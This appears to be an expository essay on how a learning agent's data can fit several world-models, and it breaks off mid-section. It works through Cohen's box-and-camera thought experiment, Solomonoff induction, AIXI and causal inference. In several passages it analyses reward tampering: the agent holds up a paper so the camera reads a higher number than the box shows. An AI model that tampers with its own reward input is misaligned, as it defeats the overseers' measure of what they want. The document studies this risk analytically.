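# Underdetermination of world-models in reinforcement learning and the role of simplicity priors

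## World-models, data and the camera pointed at a box

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which programs learn by acting. After each action, the program receives some information and a number called the reward, and it tries to learn which ways of acting bring more reward over time. Unless its designers give it a complete description of its surroundings, it has to work out how those surroundings respond from its own past experience alone. More than one model of the surroundings may fit that experience, a problem philosophers of science call underdetermination. This matters in practice because two models that agree about everything so far can imply that very different actions are best from now on.

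The program can try to break such a tie by favouring the simpler model, or by trying something new and checking which model still fits the results. How well either works depends a good deal on the kind of tie.

### Agents, histories and models

Researchers call the program an agent and its outputs actions. After each action, the agent receives an observation (whatever its sensors deliver) and a reward (a single number). The agent's history is the sequence of actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy is a rule that picks the next action from the history. The goal is to find a policy that collects a lot of reward in the long run.

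A world-model is a hypothesis about how the environment responds to the agent. Given the agent's history and next action, it assigns a probability to each observation and reward that could follow. If $h_t$ is the history after $t$ steps, a policy has the form $\pi(a_{t+1} \mid h_t)$ and a world-model has the form $\nu(o_{t+1}, r_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_{t+1})$, where $a$, $o$ and $r$ stand for action, observation and reward.

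In the second formula, the action is to the right of the bar, so a world-model predicts what would happen after each action the agent might take, including actions it never takes. It does not predict which action the agent will take. The history tests the model only on the actions the agent took, so two models can fit the history equally well and still disagree about what would follow other actions.

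Some agents avoid this problem because they are given a correct world-model. A chess program, for example, starts with the rules of chess and needs only to find good moves. Nobody has such a program for the real world, so an agent that acts there must learn the effects of its actions as it goes. Michael Cohen, then a doctoral student at Oxford, draws this contrast in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. The agent must usually learn in a partially observed environment, where the latest observation does not reveal the full state and the agent has to infer the rest from its history.

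### The box and the camera

Cohen's interview is about *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, a paper he wrote with Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne. It opens with a thought experiment in which someone wants to use an AI system to make the world better. Measuring how good the world is would be very hard, so the thought experiment assumes a magic box that does it. The box's screen displays a number from 0 to 1 that always correctly gives the goodness of the world as a fraction of how good it could be. The natural plan is to let the agent see the number, learn how its actions change it, and choose actions that raise it.

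To get the number into the computer, somebody points a camera at the screen, a character-recognition program turns the image into a figure, and the agent's code treats that figure as the reward. Cohen remarks that economic data sent over the internet from a financial terminal would work just as well. Some physical process would still come between the quantity people care about and the number the agent receives.

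After a while the agent has a long history of rewards and wants a model of where they come from. Two candidates fit. On the distal model, the reward equals the number the box displays. On the proximal model, it equals the number the camera sees. (The camera is the nearer of the two, causally speaking, to the agent's own computation. Cohen took the terms from a puzzle in philosophy, the problem of distal content.)

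To see why the two models tie, let $b_t$ be the number on the box at step $t$ and $c_t$ the number in front of the camera. The models can agree on how actions change the world, how the state of the world sets the number on the box, and how cameras work, and differ in only one line.

$$\text{distal: } r_t = b_t \qquad\qquad \text{proximal: } r_t = c_t$$

As long as the camera has a clear view of the screen, $c_t = b_t$, and both models include that fact. Suppose the shared part gives a 30 per cent chance that the box will show 0.62 after the agent's next action. Then both models give a 30 per cent chance of a reward of 0.62. The same holds for every other value and step. The probability of a whole history is the product of these step-by-step probabilities, so the two models give the history the same probability.

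The two models fit the agent's data equally well only if, as Cohen stipulates, nothing very surprising has happened yet. If a reflection on the glass had once made a displayed 0.80 look like 0.30, and the agent had other evidence of what the box was showing at the time, its data would already distinguish the models. Other models fit a record with no such errors just as well, such as one in which the reward equals the number sent down a wire after character recognition.

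One of the interviewers asks Cohen where the reward actually comes from. He answers that one should call both models equally correct if nothing ever interrupts the channel. The question matters only if an interruption is possible.

### What equal likelihoods do to the odds

Bayes' rule states how evidence should shift belief between hypotheses. For two rivals its handiest version is in odds. With $M_d$ for the distal model, $M_p$ for the proximal model and $h$ for the history, it reads

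$$\frac{P(M_d \mid h)}{P(M_p \mid h)} \;=\; \frac{P(h \mid M_d)}{P(h \mid M_p)} \times \frac{P(M_d)}{P(M_p)}.$$

The left side is the posterior odds, the odds after seeing the data. The last fraction is the prior odds, the odds before seeing the data. The middle fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the history is under one model than under the other. The agent's action probabilities cancel in this ratio because they depend only on the history, so they contribute the same factor to the numerator and denominator.

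The likelihood ratio between the box and camera models is exactly 1. If the agent starts with odds of 4 to 1 for the distal model (a probability of 0.8 against 0.2), then after 10,000 matching observations the odds are 4 × 1<sup>10,000</sup>, which is still 4 to 1. The agent may have learnt a lot about the rest of the world by then, but it is as unsure about the origin of its reward as it was at the start.

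If each observation were 0.1 per cent more probable on the proximal model than on the distal model, the likelihood ratio after 10,000 observations would be 1.001<sup>10,000</sup>, or roughly 21,900. Prior odds of 4 to 1 for the distal model would become odds of about 5,500 to 1 against it. With enough data, Bayesian learning can pick up tiny differences between models' predictions, but it can't use data to favour one model over another if both give every observation the same probability.

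So only the prior or a new kind of data can break an exact tie. The 4 above is arbitrary, and the usual proposal for a less arbitrary figure is a simplicity prior, which gives a higher starting probability to models with shorter descriptions. New data could come from holding a sheet of paper with 0.9 written on it in front of the camera while the box displays 0.4. The distal model now predicts a reward of 0.4 and the proximal model a reward of 0.9. If each model gives the other's figure a probability of one in a thousand and puts the rest on its own, then observing either reward once multiplies the odds by about a thousand in favor of the model that predicted it, whereas the previous 10,000 observations did not change the odds at all.

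### Three grades of underdetermination

A sheet of paper can break that tie, but it could not break every tie. Two models are observationally equivalent when they assign the same probability to the data, but this definition is incomplete until we specify how the agent gets the data. It might have one particular history, unlimited passive observation, or the results of any possible course of action. Each of these gives a different degree of underdetermination.

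In the first grade of underdetermination, the models agree on the data so far but differ under some action the agent could take. *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of someone who spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The total rules out six oranges but leaves open one orange and eight apples, two oranges and six apples, and so on. Looking in the bag would show which combination they bought. Philosophers call underdetermination transient when the rivals are tied only on the evidence available so far.

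In the second grade of underdetermination, the models agree on all passively collected data but differ under intervention. Intervening on a variable, written do(*X* = *x*), means setting it from outside so that its usual causes no longer determine it. The encyclopedia illustrates the gap between correlation and causation with violent video games and playground aggression. The two may be correlated because the games make children aggressive, because aggressive children seek out the games, or because something else, such as bullying, causes both.

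Suppose half of all children are heavy players of games, and 60 per cent of heavy players are aggressive, against 20 per cent of other children. A model on which games cause aggression can reproduce these figures exactly, and so can a model on which aggression causes play. Now suppose we make a randomly chosen child a heavy player, an intervention written do(play = heavy). If games cause aggression and nothing else links the two, the chance that the child will be aggressive is 60 per cent. If aggression causes play instead, the intervention has no effect on aggression, and the chance stays at the overall rate of 40 per cent. An agent that can carry out the intervention can therefore find out which model is right, but an agent that learns only from other people's records needs some further assumption, however many records it has.

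In the third grade, the models agree under every possible sequence of actions, meaning that $\nu_1(\cdot \mid h, a) = \nu_2(\cdot \mid h, a)$ for every history $h$ and every action $a$. They are therefore the same function from histories and actions to probabilities. The two hypotheses can differ only in how they describe the world behind the observations, and no experiment available to the agent can test that difference.

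The box and the camera belong to the first grade because an agent could slide the sheet of paper into place, and the two models give different probabilities to the reward that would follow. The agent would need a robot arm or a person willing to run errands. Whether it would do this, and what it would find, are separate questions.

The grade of a pair of models depends on the agent. For a system that only reads logs of the undisturbed set-up, the same two models agree on everything it will ever receive. Telling them apart would take an intervention the system cannot make, so the pair falls in the second grade. An agent whose only outputs are chess moves would struggle to get a piece of paper in front of the camera. Cohen conceded to Hear This Idea that such an agent would learn which model is right if its moves ever made the two predictions differ, perhaps by sending a message to the people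 watching, but he thinks this would be tricky. If an agent had no way to affect what the camera sees, the tie would be permanent, as in the third grade.

### The same problem in the philosophy of science

Physicists encountered underdetermination long before anyone built a learning machine, and the philosophical literature on it began with their difficulties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two kinds. In contrastive underdetermination, more than one theory fits the same body of evidence, as with the camera and the box. Holist underdetermination arises when a prediction fails and it is unclear which belief to blame.

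The holist argument goes back to the French physicist Pierre Duhem, who held in *Physical Theory and Experiment* that no experiment in physics tests a hypothesis by itself. To get a prediction out of a hypothesis, the physicist must add others, including theories of how the instruments work. If the prediction fails, it follows only that at least one of these hypotheses is wrong. Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who cannot take a patient apart the way a watchmaker takes apart a stopped watch, and so has to guess at the source of the trouble from the state of the whole body.

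Duhem's best-known case is an experiment on light. Newton's emission theory took light to be a stream of tiny projectiles, and it implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Foucault found that it travels more slowly in water. Many people concluded that light is not made of projectiles. Duhem replied that the result refuted only the combination of the projectile hypothesis and various assumptions about the forces that act on the projectiles inside water and glass. He thought physicists who cared enough could have built a projectile theory that agreed with Foucault's result.

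Duhem also gave an example in which Poincaré rescued a claim that an experiment seemed to refute. Wiener had tested Neumann's claim about the direction in which polarised light vibrates by looking for a pattern of bright and dark bands that the claim seemed to imply. The bands did not appear. Poincaré then showed that Neumann's claim is consistent with this result if one measures the intensity of the light by the mean potential energy of the vibration instead of its mean kinetic energy.

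The same caution applies to the paper test. Suppose the paper reads 0.9 and the reward is 0.9. This result contradicts the distal model only if we also assume that the box was still displaying 0.4 and that holding up the paper did not affect the box. An agent could keep the distal model by giving up either assumption, which may or may not be sensible. Astronomers have saved a theory in a similar way with mixed results. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, they kept the theory and postulated an unseen planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune. They also tried to explain Mercury's deviations by postulating a planet, which they called Vulcan, but it does not exist.

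Duhem had a second reason for denying that a single experiment can decide between two theories, and it applies even when everyone agrees which hypothesis a failed prediction refutes. Refuting one of two contradictory theorems in geometry proves the other, but this doesn't work for theories in physics, because there may be a third possibility that nobody has thought of. Light, for example, might be neither projectiles nor waves. The wire in Cohen's set-up is a simple example of a third possibility. A reward of 0.9 is evidence against the box model, but it doesn't favor either the camera model or the wire model over the other.

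W. V. O. Quine extended Duhem's argument from physics to all knowledge. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), he wrote that statements about the world meet experience "only as a corporate body". A person can therefore hold on to any statement by making drastic enough changes to their other beliefs, if need be by pleading hallucination. Quine thought some of these changes were better than others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he expected people to favor simplicity, familiarity and scope, and to disturb their existing beliefs as little as they can.

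The philosopher Larry Laudan objected that Quine had shown only that it may be psychologically possible to keep any belief, not that it is reasonable to do so. The ordinary principles of good scientific reasoning, he argued, exclude most of the options. The encyclopedia replies that on Quine's picture those principles are themselves part of the web of belief and open to revision, which seems right as far as it goes. Similarly, a simplicity prior favours one model where the data do not, but a learning agent cannot tell from a history on which the two models tie whether the favoured model is the true one.

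Bas van Fraassen supplied the standard example of the third grade in *The Scientific Image* (1980). Newton's mechanics makes the same predictions whether the universe is at absolute rest or drifting at a constant velocity. Each speed and direction gives a different theory, so there are infinitely many, and no possible observation favours any of them. Van Fraassen's view, constructive empiricism, is that scientists need not choose among them, because the aim of science is empirical adequacy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* quotes his first, rough definition, by which a theory is empirically adequate if it is right about the observable things and events in the world. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues instead that the universe's velocity is an idle addition that should be dropped, because the theory itself implies there can be no evidence for it. Dropping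 it leaves no rival theories to choose between.

In 1991, Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin challenged the once-common presumption that every theory has an empirically equivalent rival. They argued from premises that hardly anybody disputes. What counts as observable changes as people invent instruments and methods. A theory yields predictions only with the help of auxiliary assumptions, as Duhem had said, and those assumptions change as knowledge grows. A verdict of equivalence therefore holds only relative to a state of science. Two theories that no one can tell apart today may make different predictions next year, when there is a new instrument or new background knowledge to combine them with. For example, giving the chess-playing agent an arm could lead its tied world-models to make different predictions.

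Defenders of underdetermination have replied that the argument only moves the problem. They can apply equivalence to whole systems of belief, including auxiliary assumptions, or concede that any particular rival may drop out but insist that there will always be some rival, though not always the same one. John Earman added examples from physics. Newton's theory of gravity has an equivalent version in which curved spacetime replaces the gravitational field, and general relativity allows universes whose overall shapes differ in ways that even an observer who lived forever could not detect.

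Most philosophers of science are not persuaded by the general worry about underdetermination. They argue that a few examples from highly mathematical physics show little about other fields. Philip Kitcher wants to see a rival theory before judging whether it is a serious one. That demand is reasonable, and the example of the camera and the box meets it, since the proximal model is an explicit rival that can be stated in one sentence.

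Laudan and Leplin also argued that, even if every theory had an equivalent, a theory could be supported by evidence beyond its own predictions. If one of two equivalent theories follows from a more general theory that has done well elsewhere, and the other follows from no such theory, the first has better support even though both make the same predictions. This support affects the prior odds between the two theories, and testing their shared predictions can't change the odds afterwards.

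## The view that simplicity should decide

When two models fit the data equally well, the data don't change the odds between them. Some researchers aren't very troubled by this, because they think the right way to set the starting odds is to favour the simpler model, and that an agent that does so will learn about as well as any agent could.

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, make the case for simplicity with the example of a watch that shows one o'clock. It is probably one o'clock, but the dial would look the same if it were three and the watch were two hours slow, or if it were ten and a friend had set the watch forward as a joke. A watch would be useless to anyone who thought all these explanations equally likely. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that people trust the dial because a correct watch is by far the simplest explanation.

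Rathmanner and Hutter want to reconcile two old pieces of advice. Epicurus taught that we should keep every theory that agrees with the observations. Occam's razor is usually read as advice to keep only the simplest. Rathmanner and Hutter keep all of these theories but give the simpler ones a larger share of belief.

Doing this exactly requires a numerical measure of simplicity, which Ray Solomonoff supplied. He had studied physics at Chicago in the late 1940s, where he discussed induction with the philosopher Rudolf Carnap (*Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*). In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, Solomonoff (1964) proposed to set the prior probability of a sequence of symbols by the lengths of the programs that make a computer print it. He admitted that he had few rigorous results. Leonid Levin made the proposal mathematically rigorous around 1970, and Solomonoff published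 the main theorem in 1978. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that "Solomonoff solved the problem of how to reason inductively", in much the sense that classical logic solves the problem of how to reason deductively.

### Kolmogorov complexity

A mug with a word printed on it takes longer to describe than a plain mug, and it is natural to call the plain one simpler. But the length of a description depends on the language. Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently hit on the idea of using computer programs as descriptions. Let $U$ be a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can run any program. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes $U$ produce it:

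$$K(x) = \min_p\,\{\,\text{length}(p) : U(p) = x\,\}.$$

A string of a thousand nines has low complexity because one short line of code with a loop prints it. A thousand digits from a fair lottery machine almost certainly have no such shortcut, so the shortest program that prints them has to contain the digits themselves.

The definition extends to world-models. $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest program that computes the probabilities in $\nu$, given a history and an action. Most of a realistic program for the distal model would deal with physics, cameras and the habits of people, and a program for the proximal model could reuse all of it. The two complexities might therefore be huge and still differ by only a few bits. (Which one is smaller can depend on the choice of $U$.)

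No program can compute $K$ for every object. To be sure that a program is the shortest one that prints $x$, we would have to rule out all the shorter ones. Some of those may run for a very long time without stopping, and there is no general method for determining whether they will ever stop.

### From lengths to probabilities

Solomonoff's prior gives each model the weight

$$w_\nu = 2^{-K(\nu)}.$$

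Each extra bit in a model's program halves the model's weight. There are infinitely many models, but their weights must sum to at most 1 to work as probabilities. The sum stays within this limit if no program is the beginning of another. If a coin toss decides each bit, the chance of producing a particular 20-bit program is $2^{-20}$. Since no program begins another, no sequence of tosses can produce two of them, so the chances of all the programs add up to at most 1.

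We also need a list of models to weigh. Solomonoff's successors take essentially all the computable ones, which is to say all those whose probabilities some program can work out. (For technical reasons, the modern definition also admits programs that may fall silent at some point.) The universal prior over histories is then the weighted sum of what these models predict:

$$\xi(h) = \sum_\nu 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(h).$$

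Here $\nu(h)$ is the probability that $\nu$ gives to all the observations and rewards in the history $h$, taking the agent's actions as given. Researchers call $\xi$ a mixture. To predict the next observation, the agent updates the weights by Bayes' rule and averages the models' predictions. Every computable model starts with a positive weight, but short models start with much larger weights than long ones.

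Rathmanner and Hutter use indifference to explain why the weight should halve with each extra bit rather than fall more gently. Suppose the world runs on some program of 100 bits, and we have no reason to prefer any such program to any other. If a program needs only 60 bits, we can add any 40 bits of padding without changing what it does, so it has $2^{40}$ versions among the 100-bit programs. A program that needs only 50 bits has $2^{50}$ versions. If we weight all 100-bit programs equally, the 50-bit program therefore gets $2^{10}$ times the weight of the 60-bit one, a factor of two for each bit it saves.

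This elegant argument depends on what we choose to be indifferent about. Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction* that many computable sources of random bits, not just fair coin tosses, generate the same family of universal priors. With these other sources, the simple link between a program's length and its probability disappears. Someone who doubts that short programs deserve extra weight has no strong reason to accept that all 100-bit programs are equally probable either.

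For two particular models, the rule turns Bayes' formula into

$$\frac{P(M_1 \mid h)}{P(M_2 \mid h)} = \frac{P(h \mid M_1)}{P(h \mid M_2)} \times 2^{\,K(M_2)-K(M_1)}.$$

If $M_1$ is 10 bits shorter than $M_2$, it starts out $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ times more probable. An ordinary text file uses 8 bits for each character, so 10 bits is little more than one character. A difference of 20 bits gives odds of more than a million to one. Good evidence can overcome these odds. Holding up the sheet of paper multiplied the odds by about a thousand, so one such test would cancel nearly all of a 10-bit advantage.

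### Why the mixture predicts well

The main argument for these weights is that an agent using the mixture will, in the long run, predict almost as well as if it knew the true world-model.

The argument starts from a property known as dominance. Let $\mu$ be the true environment, and assume that it is computable. Then, for every history $h$,

$$\xi(h) \;\ge\; 2^{-K(\mu)}\,\mu(h).$$

The inequality holds because the right-hand side is one of the terms in the sum that defines $\xi(h)$, and none of the other terms is negative.

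If $K(\mu)$ is 1,000 bits, the guaranteed share is only $2^{-1000}$, but it is useful because it stays the same however long the history grows. Suppose the mixture gave each new observation half the probability that $\mu$ gives it. After 1,000 steps the shortfall would reach its limit, and one more halving would violate the inequality. On balance, then, the mixture can fall short by a factor of two at most 1,000 times, even if the agent runs forever.

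Solomonoff's convergence theorem turns this into a bound on prediction error. Write $x_{<t}$ for everything observed before step $t$ and $x$ for a possible next observation. In the form that Rathmanner and Hutter give, the theorem is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\Big[\sum_{x}\big(\xi(x\mid x_{<t})-\mu(x\mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big] \;<\; K(\mu)\ln 2 + O(1).$$

The left side is the total squared difference between the mixture's probabilities and the true ones, averaged over the data that $\mu$ might generate. The $O(1)$ stands for a constant independent of the number of steps. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) restates the result as a total error of order $K(\mu)$ in every computable environment, whatever the length of the sequence.

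The proof builds on dominance in three steps.

1. Dominance implies that the natural logarithm of $\mu(h)/\xi(h)$ never exceeds $K(\mu)\ln 2$.
2. The average of this logarithm under $\mu$ is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It equals the sum of the expected divergences at the individual steps.
3. At each step, the squared error is no larger than the divergence, so the total squared error cannot exceed $K(\mu)\ln 2$ either.

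For an environment of 1,000 bits, the bound is about 693 if we ignore the constant. The expected squared error can therefore exceed 0.01 at no more than about 69,300 steps, out of infinitely many.

Describing the real world may take far more than 1,000 bits, in which case the bound looks weak. Rathmanner and Hutter therefore give a sharper bound on future errors. After $n$ observations, the expected future error is at most $(K(\mu \mid x_{1:n}) + K(n))\ln 2$ plus a constant, where $K(\mu \mid x_{1:n})$ is the length of the shortest program for $\mu$ that takes the data so far as input. Their example is an environment that repeatedly shows the same picture, which takes a million bits to describe. The original bound allows errors on the order of a million. Once the agent has seen the picture, the program only has to copy it from the data, and the bound on future errors becomes tiny. If the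 environment will later change completely, the past data help little and the bound remains large.

The assumption that the truth is computable is weaker than it may seem. Rathmanner and Hutter note that known physical laws are rules that a computer with a source of random bits could follow. They add that the mixture will do well even in an environment that no program can describe exactly, as long as some computable predictor does well there.

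Sterkenburg raises a more damaging objection, which is that the proof needs the true model to have some positive weight but doesn't need simple models to have more weight than complicated ones. We could list all the computable models in any order, give them weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and get the same theorem with $\ln(1/w_\mu)$ in place of $K(\mu)\ln 2$. He argues that dominance is what makes for good prediction here, and it isn't clear what Occam's razor adds.

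Rathmanner and Hutter claim that any other reasonable prior leads to about the same bounds or weaker ones. If a short program can compute a rival set of weights, a model with a large weight in that set has a fairly short description, consisting of the program plus a code that picks out the model. So the model's weight under the simplicity prior, $2^{-K}$, cannot be very much smaller than its rival weight. This makes the simplicity prior a safe choice for someone who knows nothing about the environment, but it does not make the environment more likely to be simple.

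### How AIXI plans

Hutter built an ideal agent, AIXI, on top of this predictor. If an agent knew its environment, decision theory would already tell it how to act: work out the expected reward of each plan and take the best. AIXI does the same calculation with the mixture in place of the unknown environment. For a fixed final step, we can write the calculation as

$$V(h) = \max_{a}\sum_{o,r}\xi(o,r\mid h,a)\,\big[\,r+V(haor)\,\big],$$

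where $V(h)$ is the most reward the agent can expect to collect from history $h$ onwards, $haor$ is the history after one more action, observation and reward, and $V$ is zero once the final step is over. AIXI takes the action that achieves the maximum. The formula contains a maximum for each of the agent's choices and an average for each response of the environment. Because every longer history comes with updated weights, the calculation also covers what the agent would learn along the way and how it could use that knowledge later.

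A single step with the box and the camera shows how much can depend on the prior. Suppose that AIXI has one action left. It can do some useful work, after which the box will display 0.55, or it can hold up a sheet of paper with 0.9 written on it while the box displays 0.4. The work brings a reward of 0.55 on either model. The paper brings 0.4 on the distal model and 0.9 on the proximal model, so if $p$ is the probability of the proximal model, its expected reward is

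$$0.4\,(1-p) + 0.9\,p = 0.4 + 0.5\,p.$$

Holding up the paper is the better choice whenever $p$ is above 0.3. If the agent considers only these two models, $p$ is about 0.001 when the distal model is 10 bits shorter, so the agent does the work, and about 0.999 when the proximal model is 10 bits shorter, so it holds up the paper. Two agents with exactly the same experiences could therefore choose differently.

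Rathmanner and Hutter describe AIXI as the most intelligent agent possible, under a definition of intelligence that Hutter developed with Shane Legg. Hutter and Legg also co-wrote *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which treats Universal AI, the theory around AIXI, as the well-understood endpoint of machine intelligence.

### An ideal that nobody can run

Neither AIXI nor the mixture can run on a real computer. The philosopher Hilary Putnam found a reason in 1963, while criticising Carnap's theory of induction. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can build an endless sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor assigns a probability of one half or less. The sequence is computable because this procedure generates it, but the predictor never learns to predict it. So no computable predictor can have the guarantee that Solomonoff's mixture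 has.

Solomonoff maintains in *Abstracts of Selected Publications* that this is no obstacle to practical prediction. He thought of his method as a gold standard to approximate. Rathmanner and Hutter compare it to perfect chess, which would require searching the game to the end. Nobody can do that, but programs that search a small part of the game tree beat the world champion. One approximation of AIXI, MC-AIXI-CTW, considers only models that predict from the last few symbols, gives shorter codes to the simpler ones, and chooses actions by sampling possible futures.

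Approximating the mixture can weaken the guarantee far more in a single environment than on average. Li and Teng show this for predictors whose total log loss, a standard measure of prediction error, is on average at most $\eta$ bits worse than the mixture's. The additional squared error is only of order $\eta$ when averaged over environments weighted by their priors, but it can be of order $\eta \times 2^{K(\mu)}$ in a single environment $\mu$. If $\eta$ is a thousandth of a bit and $K(\mu)$ is 30 bits, $\eta \times 2^{K(\mu)}$ is about a million, whereas the exact mixture's error is of order 30.

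Their worst case is a predictor that copies the mixture except after one opening, where it guesses at random. The mixture gives this opening a very low probability, so the guesses hardly affect the average, but they ruin the predictions in an environment that always begins that way. This is a problem for using an approximate predictor to settle the tie between the box and the camera. A history in which somebody has held a piece of paper in front of the camera may well be rare, so an approximation that is excellent on average could still predict badly after it.

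### Why the theorem cannot break a tie

Even the exact mixture need not favour the true model over an equivalent rival. Suppose the reward really comes from what the camera sees, and that $K$ is 1,000 bits for the distal model and 1,010 bits for the proximal one. As long as the camera has a clear view of the screen, both models give the history the same probability, and

$$\frac{P(M_d \mid h)}{P(M_p \mid h)} = \frac{2^{-1000}\,M_d(h)}{2^{-1010}\,M_p(h)} = 2^{10} = 1{,}024.$$

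The false model stays ahead by 1,024 to 1, even after ten billion observations. This is consistent with the convergence theorem, because the two models predict the same rewards from the undisturbed camera. The mixture therefore predicts those rewards correctly whichever model has more weight.

The theorem also applies if the distal model is true. The bound is then about 693 instead of 700, and the agent sees the same data. Because the guarantee holds in both cases, the agent can't use it to find out which model is true.

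Rathmanner and Hutter accept that the mixture may not identify the truth. They write that a predictor can make good predictions without knowing the correct model, and that only the predictions matter in practice. That seems fair for a predictor that only observes, but an agent also has to compare actions it has never tried. The proof of the theorem carries over to agents because dominance holds for any sequence of actions, but the average is then over the histories that the agent's own policy produces. If the policy never leads to a blocked camera, the average doesn't include the agent's predictions about blocked cameras, so those predictions can be arbitrarily bad.

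Suppose somebody holds up the paper with 0.9 on it while the box displays 0.4. With odds of 1,024 to 1 for the distal model, the mixture gives the actual reward, 0.9, a probability of about 0.2 per cent. This is a very poor prediction, but its squared error is only about 2, and the theorem's bound on the total squared error is 700. The test brings the odds down to roughly even, and a second one would put the true model ahead by nearly a thousand to one. The agent recovers quickly once it has the right data, but it could be badly wrong about the first such test after any number of years of perfect predictions.

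The watch is a less troublesome case because its owner can check it against another clock, and most people have done so often enough to know that watches are usually right. Some of the confidence that Rathmanner and Hutter attribute to simplicity surely comes from this experience. In a strict tie, nobody has such experience, and the figure of 1,024 reflects only the lengths of two programs.

### Picking one model or keeping them all

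The minimum description length principle (MDL) is a more practical relative of Solomonoff's method. In its basic form, it picks the model $M$ that minimises

$$L(M) + \log_2\frac{1}{M(h)}.$$

The first term is the length of the model's description in bits. The second is the number of bits needed to encode the data using the model, which is small if the model predicts the data well. A more complicated model is therefore preferred only if it shortens the encoding of the data by more than it lengthens the description. MDL uses a limited class of models and codes to keep the calculation feasible. If we could use $K(M)$ for the first term, MDL would select the model with the largest term in the mixture $\xi(h)$.

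When the models tie, the second term is the same for both, so MDL picks the shorter one even if it is shorter by a single bit. The mixture would favor it by only 2 to 1 for that one bit. This can change what an agent does. If the distal model is one bit shorter, the proximal model keeps a probability of 1/3, and in the example with one action left, holding up the paper has an expected reward of about 0.57. Useful work gives 0.55, so AIXI would hold up the paper. An agent that had used MDL to settle on the distal model would expect only 0.4 from the paper and would do the work.

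Keeping every model also leads to better guarantees. In *Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Hutter (2005) studied a version of MDL that uses only the shortest program that reproduces the data so far. The probabilities it gives to whole sequences are extremely close to those of Solomonoff's mixture. Its predictions converge to the truth in deterministic environments, though some may do so slowly, but they do not converge in general in stochastic ones.

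An MDL agent can switch models if new data count against its choice, just as the weights in the mixture can shift. But if the agent plans with the chosen model alone, it has no reason to look for such data, because under that model the source of the reward is already settled.

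## The view that experiment should decide

When several models fit an agent's data equally well, the agent can try a new action and see what happens instead of letting its prior choose between them. Causal inference researchers tend to see such a tie as a sign that the agent has only observed the world or only repeated its usual actions.

Mathematical proofs support this view. Some show that observation alone leaves some effects of actions undetermined, and others show that certain learned world-models get those effects right if the agent's actions are varied enough. But the proofs hold only under certain conditions, and an agent built to collect reward may not run the experiments even when it could.

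### Watching and intervening

Suppose two lamps, X and Y, are each either on (1) or off (0) on a given day. In the coin world, somebody out of sight tosses a fair coin every morning and switches both lamps on for heads and both off for tails. In the copying world, the coin decides only X, and a sensor makes Y copy X. A daily record of the lamps would look the same in both worlds, with both lamps on about half the time and both off the rest.

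A structural causal model is the standard way to write down how the worlds differ. It contains a mechanism for each variable, which computes the variable's value from its causes, and a probability distribution over whatever lies outside the model. With $Z$ for the coin, the mechanisms are

$$\text{coin world: } X := Z,\; Y := Z \qquad\qquad \text{copying world: } X := Z,\; Y := X.$$

The intervention do(*X* = 1) deletes the mechanism for $X$, puts $X := 1$ in its place and leaves everything else alone. In the coin world, Y still follows the coin, so

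$$P(Y=1 \mid do(X=1)) = P(Z=1) = 0.5.$$

In the copying world, Y follows X, and the same probability is 1.

The ordinary conditional probability $P(Y=1 \mid X=1)$ is 1 in both worlds. If we find lamp X on, we can infer that the coin came up heads and that Y is therefore on, but if we switch X on ourselves, we learn nothing about the coin.

Suppose we switch X on, and Y is on too. This is twice as probable in the copying world, so the odds in its favour double. Ten such mornings in a row multiply the odds by 1,024, exactly cancelling a 10-bit advantage for its rival in a simplicity prior. If Y is off even once when we switch X on, the copying world is ruled out.

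Which lamp we switch also matters. In a reversed world, the coin decides Y, and X copies Y. Switching X on can't distinguish the coin world from the reversed world, because Y follows the coin in both. We would have to switch Y on and look at X.

### The causal hierarchy

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about causes into three layers, which he calls seeing, doing and imagining. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate doing with a driver who asks whether braking hard will avoid an accident. Afterwards, the driver might ask whether the braking prevented the accident, which is a question about imagining. Reinforcement learning is mostly concerned with questions about doing.

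Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, proved that for almost every structural causal model, data from one layer of the hierarchy leave questions in the layers above it open. The exceptions have measure zero, meaning that a randomly chosen model has zero probability of being one. More data from the same layer or more computing power doesn't help. To learn the effects of actions from observations, we need to assume something about the causes or intervene.

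*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) shows that, without further assumptions, passive data never determine the effects of all interventions. A believer in simplicity might find this more convincing than a result about "almost every" model, which could fail for every computable model. Computable models have measure zero among all possible models, and Solomonoff's prior puts all its weight on them.

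When some variables affect others, we can construct a rival in which one hidden random draw sets all the variables at once, with the joint probabilities that we observe. This rival fits the passive data perfectly, even though no variable in it affects another. For the copying world, this construction gives the coin world.

The camera and the box are a slightly different case because the agent has a single history rather than a probability distribution. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) studies such ties between deterministic models, which agree on a recorded history but differ under intervention. It measures how far one has to depart from that history for the difference to show.

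### Two gaps in recorded data

Many robots learn from recordings of people or other robots at work. Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, asks what a learner can infer from such recordings about the effects of actions, even with infinitely many of them and no statistical errors. He proves that the recordings can be insufficient in two ways, and gives a pair of environments for each.

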